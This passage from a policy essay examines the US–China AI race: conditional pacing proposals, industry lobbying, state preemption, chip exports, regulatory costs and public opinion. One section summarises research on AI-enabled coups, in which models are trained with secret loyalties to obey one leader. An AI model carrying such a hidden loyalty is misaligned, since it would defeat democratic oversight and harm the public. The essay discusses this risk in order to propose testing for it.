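Pacing could also serve as an opening offer. The history of nuclear testing gives reasons for both caution and hope. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. President Eisenhower later said that the United States was free to resume, but the Soviets did so first, in September 1961, after preparing in secret. The next month they exploded the largest bomb ever made. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere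 as long as other countries did not, and the partial test ban followed eight weeks later.

Kennedy risked little with his promise because it was conditional and other countries could easily check whether the Soviets were complying. An American offer on AI could work similarly. Washington might hold frontier training below a stated size for six months, keep its chip controls, and extend the limit only if Beijing declared its large data centers and opened a few of them to inspection. If Beijing refused, the United States would have lost part of its lead, but it would have had six months for safety work and learned more about China's intentions.

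## Who gains and who pays inside the United States

Much of the talk about a race with China comes from companies that sell AI, chips and weapons, and they would profit from many of the policies they defend by citing that race. That is a reason to check their claims, but the claims can still be right. The test for a policy is whether the facts about China would justify it even if nobody stood to profit.

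### Companies and the China argument

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the argument for racing China. Lu's companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, presents much of the evidence. It compares companies' advertisements, testimony and submissions to the government with the contracts they won and the backgrounds of the officials who made policy.

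The article dates American fears of losing an AI race to China's national AI plan of 2017. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they asked for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large military contracts. By 2025 OpenAI was citing China to justify every proposal in its submission for the AI Action Plan, including looser copyright rules for training data.

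The idea of an AI race with China has been used to justify very different policies under two presidents. Biden's officials, some of whom worried that AGI was near, used it to restrict chip sales. Trump's officials have used it mostly to remove rules and sell American technology abroad. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that an earlier, general concern about the misuse of advanced AI had narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022.

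This record shows that companies made the argument often and for many purposes, but not how much difference they made, because nobody knows what Washington would have done without them. Others also paid for influence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks and closely linked to Anthropic, funded two of the research groups that seem to have shaped Biden's thinking. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

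### State laws and safety rules

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Arbel and Tokson quote a trade group leader who called the moratorium "important in the race against China". They also quote advertisements that warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

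The White House then tried to get around Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Colorado rewrote its AI law the following May, before any court had ruled on suits brought by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

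Congress has since considered narrower limits on the states. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its sponsors then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. In November one sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

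The industry's best argument for a single national law has little to do with China. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says that conflicting state rules cost small companies the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some states, for example, make websites check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can use to do so. One national law would solve that problem however strict it was, and few small companies would come near the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

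Schruers's association estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

Fast progress is also a reason not to restrict the states. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposes the three-year limit.

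Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models, cited China. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as the companies wanted, but it is not clear that he did so because of China. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

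### Opposite conclusions about chips

Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want America to win, but they disagree about selling chips to China. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to lobby personally to persuade Trump to lift a ban on sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions. Huang argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American-designed chips, while Anthropic wants tighter controls.

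Nvidia and Anthropic each take a position on chip exports to China that suits their business. In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that new restrictions would cost it about $8 billion in sales that quarter. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and needs many chips itself, so it gains if fewer go to China.

The disagreement over selling advanced chips to China is partly about how near AGI is. If it is close, every chip that goes to China may help a rival reach it. If it is distant, it may matter more that the world builds on American technology, which chip sales encourage. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". That view gives a reason to sell chips, but it removes the most urgent reason for skipping safety rules. The administration has nonetheless cited the race with China as a reason for seeking fewer rules.

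### Whether rules lose the race

According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the case for deregulation assumes that a burst of unregulated development will create a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than careless deployment takes away. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, rejects all three assumptions. The first and third depend on how fast AI spreads and how dangerous it is. The second is about the cost of regulation.

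Most of his evidence on cost comes from other industries. After Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hold itself to deadlines, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Financial companies that tested products under the supervision of British regulators raised 15 percent more money. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules often encouraged innovation.

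These examples show that regulators can work faster and that good rules sometimes pay for themselves, but not that review has no costs. Ten months is still longer than the estimated American lead over China, and the British companies had applied to take part, so they may have been stronger to begin with. One survey that Abiri presents as early evidence on AI regulation asked investors about digital assets. As a counterexample, he cites the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

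Europe's experience is also mixed. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy. But when the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied Google's app store in 2022, they found that Europe's privacy law had driven out about a third of the apps and halved the arrival of new ones.

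That law applied to thousands of small developers, while most proposals for frontier AI would apply to a few very large ones. If a safety law required a laboratory to hire 100 people at $1 million a year each, the total would be about an eighth of one percent of the $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025. California's current frontier law, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't make them wait for approval. The law is too new for its cost to have been measured well, but it seems unlikely to delay a model by much.

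Chinese developers face stricter rules than American ones before they can offer a chatbot to the public. Since August 2023 they have had to file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Baidu held back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while it completed an assessment. These binding rules had been in force for 17 months when David Sacks complained in January 2025 that Biden had burdened American companies with his AI order without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not."

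The Chinese government also worries about speed. It dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft 2023 rules before adopting them, and most leading models later cleared the review process within weeks. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's regulation is lenient enough to give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The rules cover only services offered to the public, so a laboratory can keep training new models while it waits for clearance. Officials use the rules largely to control political content, so China's experience is weak evidence of what it would cost to test models for dangerous hacking or biological skills.

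Advocates of racing can reply that even a short delay matters when progress is fast. If capability doubles every four months, a one-month delay leaves a developer with about 16 percent less capability than it would otherwise have. Whether the delay grows depends on how the rule works. If the laboratory can train its next model while regulators test the last one, it stays one month behind schedule. If it has to wait for approval before starting the next model, and each model takes four months, a one-month review makes every cycle five months long, and after two years the laboratory would be almost five months behind.

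The reply is therefore a strong argument against rules that stop training, but a much weaker one against requiring tests before release. Arbel and Tokson want the government to weigh the costs and benefits of each rule, as it does with medicines and cars. A rule that would eliminate much of the American lead over China might not meet that standard, while most reporting requirements would.

### Power bills and earlier benefits

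Data centers used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that they would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. The effect on prices is clearest in PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. In 2025, PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing one year's generating capacity to current and expected data center demand. That is about $140 per person, though businesses pay part of it.

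State governments also give up tax revenue. Virginia's sales tax exemption saved data center companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

Voters have begun to object to data centers, passing more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Senate voted 73 to 25 that month to advance a bill that would direct federal energy regulators to protect other customers from data centers' energy costs. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had earlier described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election.

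Racing causes only some of these costs. Data centers also serve hospitals, banks and individual users, and they would need power even if China had no AI industry. But power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so prices rise more when demand grows quickly. Companies also cite the race when they ask the government for help. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a shift from simple deregulation to a policy in which the government buys AI and removes obstacles to the industry's construction projects. Even Anthropic, which favors more safety rules than most of its competitors, warned in 2025 that an energy shortage might force American developers overseas.

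In return, Americans might get the benefits of AI sooner. Suppose better AI would eventually raise national income by 5 percent, or about $1.5 trillion a year. Getting it a month earlier would be worth about $125 billion. The medical benefits could matter more. Cancer kills about 50,000 Americans a month, so if AI led to treatments that halved the death rate, getting them a month earlier could save about 25,000 lives.

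These figures assume that a month's delay in training a model delays the benefits by a month. Clinical trials take years, and many businesses don't yet make good use of the models they have, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

Even if a month's delay cost the full $125 billion, a small reduction in risk could justify it. If a catastrophe would cost Americans ten years' national income, or $300 trillion, a delay that lowered its probability by 0.04 percentage points would be worth about as much as it cost. Lives saved by faster progress would raise the value of speed, but a catastrophe that killed many people would raise the value of caution too.

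### Who would control the winning AI

Presidents and generals need other people to carry out their orders, and coups have failed because soldiers or civil servants refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and civil servants. A leader could replace them with AI systems that obey him alone. A developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts, or a small group could keep the best planning and hacking abilities for itself.

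A race with China makes it easier for a few people to control the most powerful AI. Secrecy limits how many people know what a system can do, and a military rushing to deploy AI may not check whom it actually obeys. A government crash program would put the strongest AI under the president's control, while a race among companies leaves it with a few unelected executives.

The companies and the government may not be very good checks on each other, because the people who would have to restrain one another already work closely together. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and several of his senior AI officials came from technology investment or AI companies. According to Lau and colleagues, when Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly. None of this proves that anyone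 plans to misuse AI.

Advocates of racing can answer that Chinese dominance would threaten American self-government more, and that several strong American companies are safer than one. Restraint can also concentrate power. The administration's unpublished licensing system, for example, lets officials favor some companies over others. Congress could reduce that danger by making the licensing criteria public and letting companies appeal in court, neither of which would slow a careful developer much. It could also require independent tests of AI systems for hidden loyalties before the armed forces adopt them.

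### What Americans say they want

In late June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked American voters about racing China on AI. Half thought the United States should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". Only 23 percent preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The wording favors the cautious option by including a halt to China's development, which Washington may not be able to achieve.

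Gallup found an even larger majority for safety when it surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question didn't mention China. Gallup's partner in the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America in its technological competition with China, so groups that want to slow AI down aren't the only ones finding majorities for safety.

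Both surveys came before the break-ins and training pauses of 2026. In an exit poll that November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. That figure does not separate voters who fear superintelligence from those who are angry about their electricity bills.

Americans seem to want safety rules even if the rules slow AI development somewhat. These polls don't measure how many would still want them if the rules let China close, for example, two months of a seven-month gap.
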